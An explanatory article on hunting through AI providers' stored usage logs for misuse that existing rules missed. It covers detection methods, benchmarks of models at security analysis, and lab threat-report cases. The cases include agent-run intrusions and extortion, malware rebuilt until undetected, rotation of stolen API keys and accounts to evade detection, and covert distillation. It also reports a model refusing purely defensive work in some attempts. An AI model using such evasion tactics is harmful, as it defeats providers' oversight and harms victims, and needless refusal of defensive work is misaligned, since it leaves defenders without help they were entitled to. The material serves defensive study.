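# Searching stored AI usage logs for misuse that no existing rule anticipated

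## What it means to hunt through AI logs

Companies that offer AI models over the internet keep records of how people use them. A *retrospective hunt* is a search of those records, begun without an alert, for misuse that the company's existing rules missed. An *existing rule* is any filter, classifier or written signature that was already running when the misuse happened. A classifier is a program, often a language model, that scores text for a given kind of harm. Misuse means anything the companies forbid, such as fraud, breaking into computers, covert propaganda and help with weapons.

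The large providers hire people to do this work. OpenAI's job advertisement *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* is for someone to "proactively hunt for" malicious activity using internal usage data. Another, *Technical Abuse Investigator*, includes work on activity "that falls outside existing safeguards". These advertisements are evidence that the company wants the work done, but they don't indicate how much misuse it finds.

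### What an interaction log holds

The material to search is the *interaction log*, the stored record of an AI system's use. For an ordinary chat, it can include the user's prompts and uploads, the model's answers, timestamps, account and payment details, the network address, and any classifier scores for the exchange.

An agent session leaves a longer record. An agent is a model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or control a web browser. One instruction from the user may set off hundreds of tool calls, and the log can hold each command along with the output, error message or screenshot that came back. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a post from Anthropic, describes single interactions that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, or word fragments, with images mixed in. These records are also the ones that matter most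 for computer crime. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, 80% of which had misused Claude Code, its agentic coding tool. The prompts and tool calls were detailed enough to grade each operator's skill.

Providers differ in what they store. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern models in use, compares several providers' policies. OpenAI by default logs prompts and responses for all use of its API, the interface through which other software calls a model. Google's Vertex AI, on its standard terms, keeps prompt logs for investigation when a classifier flags suspicious activity. If a provider stored only what its classifiers flagged, investigators could not search its logs for misuse that the classifiers missed.

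Where the logs do exist, they contain information that nobody outside the provider can see. When a company receives a phishing email written with AI, the provider may have the request for it, the earlier drafts, the list of targets and the script that sent it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation in which AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operators' malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected, while a victim would see at most the finished version.

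But a provider's logs show only part of the misuse. Misusers spread their work over several companies' models, so an investigator at any one company gets "just a glimpse", as OpenAI's Ben Nimmo put it in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Some use stolen API keys, so the account details in the log belong to a victim. If a model runs on the misuser's own machine, the provider has no log. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) expected threat actors to move to local models within a year and providers to lose this visibility as a result. He was too pessimistic, at least about the timing. Anthropic's 2026 cases run to August of that year and include suspected state groups that were still using a hosted model.

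### One example, four activities

Sumers and colleagues give an example that helps distinguish hunting from related work. A user asks an agent to click a button on a website. The user may be a developer testing the page, or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Suppose 400 accounts each send 30 such requests a day.

*Real-time blocking* means judging a request or output while the system is processing it, and stopping it if it breaks the rules. Here a classifier scores "click the blue button" and has to let it pass, because a rule that blocked such requests would also block every honest tester.

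*Offline monitoring* means running automated checks on stored interactions after the user has had an answer. Because no user is waiting, the checks can take longer and use more computation, which is why Anthropic expects in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that they can outperform real-time classifiers. They can also examine several requests together. Sumers and colleagues' system summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, usually for one user at a time. It would have a fair chance of catching a single account that clicked ten thousand times, but if 400 accounts each clicked thirty times a day, it may report them as 400 testers.

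*Magnet* (2026) finds that checks confined to one session fail when a harmful goal is spread over many harmless-looking sessions, and recommends tracking what a user has accumulated over time. This requires knowing which sessions belong to the same user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that its own user-level defence assumes a stable identifier, such as an account, and that an attacker can escape it by rotating accounts. Rotating accounts takes extra effort, and it may create unusual patterns that are visible only across the whole platform.

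An *investigation from a lead* starts with a first sign of the problem, called a *lead*, such as an alert, a tip, a public report or an odd cluster in the data. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic gets leads from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. In the example, an advertising network reports three suspicious visitors. The investigator finds the three accounts behind them, notices that they share a payment card, and uses the card to find the other 397.

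A *retrospective hunt* is a search of stored logs for misuse that nobody has reported and no rule has flagged. It starts with a *hypothesis*, a testable statement of what a misuser might be doing and what trace it would leave in the logs. For example, an analyst might reason that AI agents able to click must have made click farms cheaper to run, and that somebody has probably noticed. The logs would then show many new accounts sending near-identical prompts, aimed at the same few pages, at regular hours. The analyst searches last month's logs for that combination. The goal is to find a *tactic*, a way of working that a misuser repeats, rather than any one prompt, account or address. If the search succeeds, the analyst can write the tactic down as a new rule and then run that rule over older logs to find earlier cases, a step called a *look-back*.

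### Where the borders blur

Real systems do not fit these definitions neatly. The monitor that Sumers and colleagues describe has a written list of harms to look for and an instruction to flag overtly harmful use that the list leaves out. It once flagged attempts to buy precursors for explosives, which the list did not cover. By the definitions above, this was offline monitoring because the check was already running, but it found the kind of misuse that people hunt for.

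A lead can also be hard to tell apart from a hypothesis. Anthropic's *Threat Collections Engineer*, another job advertisement, describes software that takes in security news, has Claude extract the attackers' methods and generates "targeted hunting queries" from them. Elastic's *From Hypothesis to Action*, a vendor's account of ordinary network hunting, also starts with published research, which prompts an analyst to re-examine archived server logs. It is sensible to call a report a lead if it names accounts or addresses on the provider's own service, and to call the work a hunt if the provider is searching its own logs for a method that the report says somebody used elsewhere.

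In Help Net Security's *What vibe hunting gets right about AI threat hunting*, Aqsa Taylor of the security firm Exaforce describes hunts in which the hypothesis is only implicit, because an AI scans the data for anything that does not fit. Taylor considers a person still in charge if the analyst can explain, in their own words, why they are pursuing a line of investigation. Her test is also good because a written hypothesis can turn out wrong, while a search for "anything odd" always returns something.

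This blurring makes it hard to measure what hunting finds. Guru and colleagues found their 832 accounts through "a combination of automated safeguards and investigations" but don't separate the two, so readers can't tell how many of the accounts came from hunting.

### Where the practice comes from

Hunting predates chatbots and comes from network security, where defenders long focused on keeping intruders out. O'Reilly's *Threat Hunting and Its Goals* describes hunting as the result of abandoning that approach and assuming that the enemy is already inside. Accounts differ on who thought of it first. Richard Bejtlich, who directed incident response at General Electric, wrote an influential article on hunting in 2011. In TaoSecurity's *The Origin of Threat Hunting* (2017), he traces the word to the US Air Force, which popularised the term "hunter-killer" in the mid-2000s. Tony Sager says he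 invented the idea at the National Security Agency in the same years, according to The CyberWire's *Word Notes 11.16.21* (2021).

Bejtlich contrasted hunting with "matching", which means comparing traffic against signs that defenders already know. The US government's catalogue of security controls later made a similar distinction. Its threat hunting entry, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *RA-10 Threat Hunting*, calls for organisations to track down threats that "evade existing controls".

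Matching is not enough because the signs are cheap to change. The usual ones are network addresses and file hashes, a hash being a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Alter one byte of the malware and the fingerprint is different. In 2013 the security specialist David Bianco arranged such signs in what he called the Pyramid of Pain, by how much it hurts an attacker when defenders can detect them. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, a post from a security company that employed Bianco, puts hashes and addresses among the easy ones to collect and to evade, and habits of behaviour among the hard ones. The defender pays for this too. DShield's *IOC's turning into IOOI's* calls the same figure a "Pyramid of Effort", since matching an address is trivial and recognising behaviour reliably is not. (Matching has its own errors: a cloud address that belonged to an attacker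 last week may belong to an innocent customer today.)

*TTP-Based Hunting* (Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues, 2019) makes the fullest argument for searching by behaviour. It is a manual from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Daszczyszak and colleagues argue that an intruder on a Windows network has to work with what Windows allows, so there are relatively few ways to steal a password or move to the next machine, and inventing another takes a lot of effort. They also warn that sensors which record only alerts are of little use to a hunter, who needs to see the activity that raised no alert.

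This reasoning seems to carry over to AI logs only in part. The premise that some misusers have already got through applies easily, but the argument from constraint is weaker because a request can be worded in endless ways. Hunters therefore have to look for constants in the tool calls, the timing, or the combined output of a group of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly describes a focus on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". Another difference is that a network intruder has no right to be on the network, whereas an AI misuser is usually one customer among millions, so searching for misusers also means searching through other customers' logs.

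### ATT&CK, and what counts as new

MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, compiled from openly reported incidents. In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, which is narrower than the everyday sense used above. Lateral movement, for instance, is the tactic of getting from one machine to others. Under each tactic, the catalogue lists techniques for achieving that aim, each with an ID number. Investigators like the catalogue because it gives them a shared vocabulary and hypotheses to test.

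"New" misuse is hard to define. Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity, and every one fitted a category in the version of ATT&CK then current. This doesn't show that nothing new happened, because they had set out to sort behaviour into ATT&CK's categories, and an exercise of that kind tends to produce matches. On their own reading, the most dangerous operators stood out because they used an AI agent that chained the techniques together and decided what to do next, and ATT&CK had no ID for this.

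So it helps to grade novelty, measured against what the provider's rules and policies and the public catalogues already listed when the misuse took place:

1. **A known tactic by a new actor.** A gang that nobody has seen before uses a chatbot to polish phishing emails, as others have done.
2. **A known harm by a new tactic.** Espionage is old. An agent that runs most of the intrusion by itself was new when investigators first met it.
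3. **A harm nobody had listed.** No policy, rule or catalogue described the damage, let alone the method.

The click farm would get the second grade when somebody first ran one through AI agents, and the first grade when a competitor copied it a month later. The explosives precursors are harder to grade, but the second grade fits better than the third. They were missing from one monitor's list, but bomb-making was already a known harm. Much of what providers catch probably belongs in the first grade. Nimmo told reporters in October 2025 that OpenAI mostly saw threat actors using ChatGPT to improve their existing tactics, and seldom to create new ones.

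Misuse can also escape a rule without being new. A rule can miss a familiar kind of misuse because someone set its threshold too high. Finding such a case is useful, even though it doesn't reveal a new kind of misuse.

### What the evidence has to answer

Published cases can show that hunting finds new misuse of a given grade, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 report as its most notable and novel, and says they are not typical.

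A hunt searches records of past activity, so some of the harm may be done before anyone looks. *Detection delay* is the time from the first act of misuse to the first action against it. A hunt that takes six months to produce a good rule may still be worthwhile, even though the rule comes too late for people defrauded in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes looking for attack patterns across many accounts, and any search that broad takes in many conversations from users who did nothing wrong. A hunt has to look at traffic that no classifier flagged, but Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that having people review such traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of a modern AI service.

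## How a hunt proceeds from hypothesis to new rule

AI companies publish very little about the queries they run on their logs. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence page outlines an investigation in six steps (detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share) but includes no queries. Anyone who wants the detail has to piece it together from public network security manuals and hints in the companies' job advertisements. The result is plausible, but a given company may do things in a different order.

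Most of this process is based on two public methods. Splunk, which makes log-search software, published PEAK, which Bianco describes in *Hypothesis-Driven Hunting with the PEAK Framework*. Financial firms in the Dutch Payments Association created TaHiTI, which Intel 471's *How AI can (and can’t) help in threat hunting* (2025) summarises. The two methods hardly differ. In both, the analyst writes a hypothesis, revises it as results come in, and hands the findings to the people who write detection rules.

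In an invented example, a provider's logs for last month hold 10 million conversations, and 400 of them, from 40 accounts, belong to a fraud campaign that the analyst doesn't yet know about. The fraudsters advertise flats they don't own, have the model write fluent letters to would-be tenants in the local language, and collect deposits by bank transfer. No existing rule catches them, because each letter on its own could come from an honest landlord.

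### From a hunch to a testable statement

The idea for a hunt might come from outside intelligence, such as a police warning about landlords who are always abroad and always reply within a minute. It might come from a new model capability. For example, a model that can now hold a convincing phone call is useful to anyone who used to pay a fraudulent call centre. Or the analyst might notice a gap in the rules. The role in OpenAI's job advertisement *Quantitative Intelligence Analyst* includes finding risks "before they are well-defined" and running stress tests that expose gaps in coverage.

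Bianco calls such an idea a topic, which the analyst must still turn into a hypothesis. His example begins with stolen data leaving a network, which can happen in too many ways to check. He first narrows this to one method, DNS tunnelling, which hides the data inside the lookups computers make to find web addresses. He then narrows it to one kind of data, financial records. The analyst now knows which logs to pull and what an abnormal entry would look like.

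Bianco also has the analyst fill in four items: actor, behaviour, location and evidence. For the flats, he would allow the actor to stay blank. The behaviour is asking for a deposit before any viewing. Bianco uses location to mean part of a network, but in AI logs it would be part of the customer base, such as chat accounts opened in the past 90 days. The evidence is prompts in which the owner is abroad, nobody can show the flat, and the tenant must transfer money soon. The analyst should also write down what would disprove the hypothesis, such as finding that the account holders own the flats and let them.

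Sometimes misuse leaves no trace in the text of a conversation. Anthropic's 2026 threat report describes a group of dating apps on which Claude played invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operator's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no exchange showed the deception or the payments. A hunter would have had to look at something like the volume of messages, or the proxy server through which the operator routed its traffic. Misusers can also pad their history with harmless chatter. *Magnet* reports that methods which compress a user's history along a single dimension can lose the relevant signal in noisy content. A hypothesis about slow, spread-out misuse should therefore probably name several traces.

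### Writing the query and narrowing the candidates

The job advertisements mention Python and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Anthropic's Threat Collections Engineer also maintains YARA rules, written patterns for matching text or files, and builds tools for testing them on real data. A crude first query for the flats might look for new accounts whose prompts mention a deposit and an owner who is away. A language model can then read the results and answer a more careful question about each conversation.

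Reading conversations at random works badly when the misuse is rare, though it would be simpler. The fraud appears in 400 of 10 million conversations, a share *p* of 0.00004. A random sample of *n* conversations has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of including at least one of them, or about 18% for 5,000 conversations. At two minutes each, the analyst would read for more than four working weeks with an 82% chance of finding nothing. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, the analyst would have to read about 75,000 conversations.

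A filter does better, though not by as much as its error rates suggest. Suppose it has 90% *recall*, meaning that it catches 90% of the real cases, and a *false positive rate* of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It catches 360 of the 400. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,600 harmless ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged items that are real misuse, is therefore 360 in 10,360, or 3.5%. Now suppose a slower second check keeps 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones:

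| Stage | Real cases | Harmless | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 400 | 9,999,600 | 10,000,000 | 0.004% |
| After the filter | 360 | about 10,000 | about 10,360 | 3.5% |
| After the second check | 324 | about 200 | about 524 | 62% |

Most of the conversations the filter flags are harmless because harmless conversations are so common. Perfect recall would raise the filter's precision only to 3.8%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 26%. Analysts improving a query should usually work on false positives first.

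The second check only helps this much if it makes different mistakes from the filter. Some tenants will paste a suspicious letter into the chat and ask whether it is a scam. The letter contains every phrase the filter looks for, and a second check that reacts to the same phrases will keep those conversations too.

Counting hits by account makes real misuse much easier to tell from false hits. The 324 surviving real conversations come from 40 accounts, or about eight each. If the 200 false hits fell at random across a large customer base, hardly any innocent account would have more than one, though in practice a busy letting agency may set off the filter every day. Counting by account also lets a hunter use a much stricter filter. One that caught only 30% of the real conversations would still be expected to hit 39 of the 40 accounts at least once, assuming ten conversations per account and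 independent misses.

### Reading, linking and ruling out the innocent

People then read the remaining 524 conversations, subject to the provider's limits on staff access to customer content. At two minutes each, this takes about 17 hours. Reading all 10,360 conversations from the first filter would have taken about 345 hours.

The instructions given to readers should not suggest the answer. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, built a test of incident analysis from public training exercises and found that many of the original questions gave away part of the answer. One asked which address was responsible for a port scan (a probe of a machine for open services). They changed it to ask first whether there was any evidence of a port scan, and only then which address was responsible. Similarly, a reader of the rental letters should be asked what the writer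 seems to want before anyone mentions fraud. It would also help to mix in some conversations that the filter did not select.

Once a few accounts look bad, the analyst searches for others linked to them, as in the click-farm example. The accounts here might share a payment card, unusual phrasing, or the bank account named in the letters. Following these links can uncover accounts that the filter missed. Accel's *Technical Scaled Abuse Threat Investigator*, a copy of an Anthropic job advertisement, describes using SQL and Python on large datasets to find coordinated networks and account farming.

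A shared network address can also link people who have nothing to do with each other. Anthropic's 2026 report describes two pools of fraudulent accounts through which Alibaba reached Claude. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same proxy services sold access to several organisations. Analysts who find a shared address may therefore have found a shared supplier. A shared bank account for the deposits would be far better evidence that the same people were behind the letters.

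Then comes the attempt to explain the whole thing away. Elastic's demonstration of a network hunt turns up one hit, a standard Windows program running under a particular user's account, and the next step is to find out whether an administrator was doing maintenance. For the flats, there are at least these innocent explanations:

- **A landlord who really is abroad.** The letters would concern one or two flats, always at the same addresses.
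- **A letting agency.** Forty employees might share a payment card and a template, but the deposits would go to the agency's own account, and some tenants would get viewings.
- **A worried tenant.** The letter would arrive in the first prompt, with a question about it.

If the same flat appears in three cities, none of these explanations fits.

The account holder may also be innocent because someone stole the API key. In Anthropic's report, a hacktivist who targeted European political parties rotated among stolen keys so that his traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. When a key has been stolen, the provider should disable it and warn the customer.

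### Acting, writing the rule, looking back

Bianco wants likely malicious activity escalated to the response team immediately. This is right when victims are losing money each day, but banning the first three accounts while the other 37 are still unknown alerts the fraudsters that someone is looking. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's two pools, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the other. An analyst who expects this will try to map most of the network before banning any accounts. How long to wait depends on how fast the harm is growing.

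The new rule should detect the tactic, a request for a deposit before any viewing, rather than a bank account number, which the fraudsters can change. The analyst should also test the rule on conversations that weren't used to write it, since a rule will nearly always fit the cases it came from.

The precision a rule needs depends on what it triggers. A rule with 62% precision would be quite good if it sent conversations to a reviewer, but if it automatically closed accounts on each hit, innocent customers would lose their accounts up to 200 times a month. Anthropic's Threat Collections Engineer is supposed to set up feedback from investigators to reduce such errors over time.

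The look-back can cover all the logs the provider has kept. If the rule produces false positives as often as the two checks did together, it will wrongly flag about 200 conversations in every month of similar size, including months before the fraud began. Six months without fraud would produce about 1,200 false flags. The analyst should therefore find the month in which the count begins to rise from 200 towards 524, and read from there. Scott Poley, a hunter at Intel 471, similarly recommends splitting the results of successful hunts into periods of time and looking for what stands out.

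In Bianco's last steps, the hunter archives the query and the data, records what the hunt confirmed or disproved, and adds any new ideas to a backlog. Hunters tend to skip these steps, but the next analyst learns from these records which ideas have already been tried and how thoroughly.

### What an empty search is worth

Most hypotheses will presumably be wrong, or at least turn up nothing. Bianco suggests setting a time limit in advance, such as three days, after which "if I don't find anything malicious, it's probably not happening". The limit is a sensible way to ration time, but finding nothing is poor evidence that the activity isn't happening unless the search would have found it.

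Suppose the analyst reads 5,000 random conversations and finds no misuse. At the 95% confidence level, the analyst still can't rule out a true rate of 3 in 5,000, because at that rate about 5% of samples this size would contain no misuse. (In general, finding no cases in *n* conversations leaves an upper limit of about 3/*n*.) Across 10 million conversations, that rate would mean 6,000 conversations with misuse, 15 times the size of the rental fraud.

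An empty result from a targeted query can be much better evidence. If the filter catches 90% of the fraudulent letters and its misses are independent, it would overlook all ten conversations from a given account about once in ten billion times. But the 90% depends on the analyst's guess about how the fraudsters would write, and if they write differently, recall may be close to zero. To test the figure, a colleague who hasn't seen the query can write 50 imitation letters to plant in the logs, and the analyst can count how many the filter finds. This estimates recall only for frauds that the colleague could imagine.

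### Letting a model look first

Alternatively, a model can look for patterns without a stated hypothesis, as in the kind of hunt Aqsa Taylor describes. Security people have done versions of this for years. Besides hypothesis-based hunts, SANS, a security training organisation, lists model-assisted hunts and baseline hunts, which establish what is normal and look for deviations. OpenAI seems to want this too, since it seeks experience with anomaly detection tools and with surfacing "novel or low-prevalence patterns" in its *Technical Intelligence Analyst* advertisement. Systems that cluster conversations by topic take a similar approach.

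The case for having software suggest hypotheses is that analysts tend to look for what they have already read about. In her Help Net Security interview, Taylor points out that the AI may flag patterns the hunter was unaware of. Hypotheses are also slow to write. Abdelwahed, Shafee and Espasa (2025) generate them automatically in *APThreatHunter*, using planning software that works out from a system's current state which attacks are possible and how they would unfold. They tested this approach on real Android malware and say that it eliminates analyst bias. That seems too strong, because somebody has to describe the system and the possible attack steps to the planner, and the hypotheses will omit whatever that person leaves out.

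The main objection is that a pattern found this way is harder to check, because the explanation comes afterwards and people are good at inventing explanations. Some patterns will also appear by chance. If a model compares 10,000 features of the logs with their normal values, and each has a one in a thousand chance of looking strange by accident, about ten will look strange even if no one is misusing anything.

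Unusual activity is often harmless, too. Lee Archinal of Intel 471 gives the example of someone who opens Word once a month, which can register as an anomaly if the system has only 30 days of data to learn from. Taylor's remedy is context, meaning a record of who each user is, what they normally do and what their peers do. A provider has this for a large business customer with a long history, but has very little for a new chat account.

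Taylor, who works for a company that sells AI security tools, says that when AI-assisted hunting fails, analysts spend most of their time closing leads the AI produced, their reports summarise its suggestions, and senior colleagues quietly rerun the hunts by hand.

Writing down a hypothesis does not protect an analyst from wishful thinking, especially when the analyst discusses it with a chatbot. Poley found that ChatGPT always seemed to support an untested idea. He got better answers by first asking narrow factual questions, such as what a command does and whether ordinary programs use it, and bringing up his theory later. His comments date from September 2025 and concern only ChatGPT, but asking factual questions first seems like good practice with any model.

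The two approaches can be combined by treating a pattern the model finds in last month's logs as a hypothesis about this month's. The analyst writes down the pattern and what they would expect to find if the activity were innocent or if it were misuse, then tests those predictions on conversations the model hasn't processed. Most patterns that arose by chance won't recur there. This takes a little time and removes most of the objection to starting with the model.

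### How well language models do the work

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one security company asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In this early use, the analysts mostly wanted help interpreting commands and wording their reports, and they made the decisions themselves. The model had no access to the company's systems, so it couldn't have run a hunt.

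Later tests let models query the logs themselves. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) had agents answer questions using 57 tables of security logs, and in July 2025 the best agent earned a reward of 0.606. By March 2026, Jajodia and colleagues had compared 11 models on tasks suited to a junior analyst. Newer models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, did significantly better than their predecessors, especially on the complex tasks, but still had much room for improvement.

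By July, much of that room for improvement was gone, at least for guided work. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used a public competition in which players investigate a website defacement and a ransomware attack at a fictional company. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points. But the competition dates from 2017 and its answers are public, so the test also measures memory. With only the questions and no logs to search, Opus 4.8 still scored 50.0%. The result for Claude Fable 5 is more convincing, because it scored 14.6% from the questions alone and 88.4% with the logs.

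Extra searches did not compensate for poorly chosen ones. Opus 4.8 made 603 tool calls over the whole test, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,938 and scored 73.9%. Doubling the DeepSeek model's budget added less than one percentage point to its score. According to Kassianik and colleagues, the agent often spent the extra money on further queries after it had already missed the key field. Refusals were a smaller problem. Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of 93 attempts, although the work was purely defensive.

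Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) got a very different result in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*. They gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no questions or hints, and asked for the exact times of the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events under every ATT&CK tactic. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it for none.

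A press release from Simbian, the company whose lab built the benchmark, gives Opus 4.6 a higher score of 46%, averaged across tactics. Both figures can be right, because the average gives a rare tactic with three events as much weight as a common one with thousands. A model that finds all three rare events and almost none of the common ones would score much higher on this average than on the share of all events found. The 3.8% figure also understates how useful the model could be to a hunter, since a few correct flags may be enough to start an investigation. It is more serious that every model effectively missed whole categories of attack.

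The two studies used different models, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 were no longer the newest by July, but most of the gap probably comes from the questions. The competition's organisers supply the hypothesis. Each question specifies what kind of thing to look for, 23 of the 31 come with answers to earlier questions, and the agent gets a hint after a wrong answer. Models seem to be good at running a hunt that someone else has framed, but as of spring 2026 they were bad at deciding what to hunt for in a large volume of raw records.

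Automated systems are fairly good at turning a description of an attack into a detection rule. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers a system that reads threat reports, including their images, and drafts rules with 92% precision and 98% recall. Most of those rules compile into queries that run. Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* is a benchmark for the same task. The 92% precision wouldn't carry over to live traffic, where precision depends on how rare the misuse is.

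None of these tests used an AI provider's logs. A model might find a rental fraud in conversations more easily than a stolen password in Windows records, because conversations are in ordinary language, which models read well, while Windows records are terse and technical. But the test designers knew which events were malicious because they had planted them. To grade a model on its real logs, a provider would first have to find the misuse some other way.

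## What the labs' threat reports show

A threat report is a company's own account of misuse that it found and stopped. OpenAI has published such reports for more than two years, and Anthropic has done so since March 2025. Because outsiders can't see the logs, these reports are the best public evidence on whether investigators find misuse that filters missed. But companies often don't say what made the investigators look, which readers need to know to judge what hunting contributes.

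Anthropic gives each actor a number beginning with GTG, for Generative Threat Group.

### Two finds credited to hunting

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) has ten case studies, and the company credits two of them to "ad hoc threat hunting".

The criminal behind GTG-2002 used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude ran the commands and helped decide which data to take and how much to demand. A file of standing instructions presented the operation as authorised security testing.

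Extortion was a known harm, but using an AI agent to carry out much of the intrusion was a new tactic. Anthropic then began building a classifier for this kind of activity and added another detection method to its standard enforcement system. This case is the clearest published example of a hunt that led to new rules. Even so, Anthropic mentions the hunting only in passing, in its account of the other case, where it says investigators found that actor the same way as the first.

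The other case was a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecoms companies, government databases and agricultural systems. The actor, who appeared to be Chinese, used Claude for advice and programming across 12 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics. That range is unusually broad, but by 2025 hackers were already known to ask chatbots for help with scripts, so the case probably belongs with known tactics used by new actors. Anthropic says it has since deployed new systems to detect such activity.

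Anthropic doesn't give the hypothesis or the query for either hunt. "Ad hoc" could describe a search that began with an analyst's idea or one that began when somebody noticed a strange account.

### Espionage run by agents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. Guru and colleagues, who later compared the campaign with other banned accounts, write that it compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The operators connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools. The agent then scouted the targets, broke in, moved through their networks and stole data, making many of the decisions itself.

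Guru and colleagues call this chaining of stages novel, and it counts as a known harm carried out by a new tactic. But the advance over GTG-2002 was smaller than "novel" suggests, because Claude Code was already running intrusions and making tactical decisions in that case. They don't say what led investigators to the campaign, but they do say that Anthropic has since been developing detection signals for long autonomous runs, for an agent's own decisions to change course, and for attacks run through connected tools.

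By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated. One example is the operation described earlier, in which AI agents rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-20006 and links it to the Russian espionage group known as Midnight Blizzard. The human operators stepped in mostly to refine the agents' instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

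Espionage is a known harm, but automatically rebuilding the malware was a new tactic. A signature for the malware would be out of date almost at once, but the provider's logs should show the repeated rebuilding. An analyst could search for that pattern without knowing what the malware looks like.

Anthropic does not say what led it to GTG-20006. It also names no specific new safeguard, saying only that it strengthened its safeguards after each cyber case. The lead may have come from a report Microsoft had published in July 2026 on one of the group's methods, which reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic mentions the report but does not say whether it helped investigators find the accounts or only confirmed what they already knew.

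### Misuse inside other people's traffic

GTG-50029 was one French-speaking hacktivist who used the stolen API keys described earlier to attack European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that he had gained access to at least 14. He took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management platform, then built a search engine to look up the movement's supporters by name.

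The usual method of counting suspicious conversations by account works poorly with stolen keys, because each account's record mixes the thief's requests with the owner's. An analyst would have to look for a change in behaviour within one account, such as a shop's customer-service key starting to be used at night to probe party websites. Anthropic again doesn't say what led it to the misuse, or describe a safeguard specific to the case. It is debatable how new the misuse was. Several other groups in the same report used stolen keys, so the tactic was becoming common by that spring, even if this combination of targets and tools was unusual.

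The largest cases by volume involve distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic objects to covert distillation by competitors, and attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. That averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day over 92 days, which is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports.

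For three of the labs, Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how busy each account was:

| Lab | Period | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Peak day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A search for unusually heavy users would find Alibaba's accounts but miss Moonshot's, whose average use looks like that of a person asking a few questions a day. Anthropic says it instead searches account metadata for signs of proxy networks, and tries to attribute a whole network to one organisation before acting against it. It doesn't say what first led it to any of the seven labs it names.

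Mass querying by rivals was already a known tactic. Anthropic had disclosed earlier campaigns in February 2026, and OpenAI had been warning about the practice since early 2025. Moonshot used what looks like a new tactic. It took requests that customers had sent to its Kimi model, forwarded them to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic's logs therefore contained requests from people who didn't know they were using Claude, including an engineer who had pasted in working passwords from several Chinese companies.

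The changes that followed are more specific than in any of the espionage cases. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers for extraction attempts and began summarising Claude's reasoning so that stolen transcripts are less useful. In Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from editing the text that precedes the reasoning, a common way to get the model to reveal that reasoning. Anthropic may now require holders of suspicious accounts to verify their identity.

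### Paperwork as a trace

Several of OpenAI's cases depended on users asking for help with office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

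OpenAI's investigators found the posts using a hashtag from the status report. Hardly anyone had seen them. On one of the YouTube channels, no video had more than four views. Other reports by the same user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and methods that didn't involve AI, such as posing as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident. OpenAI matched some of these claims to public evidence, including a fake obituary for a living activist, but couldn't confirm others.

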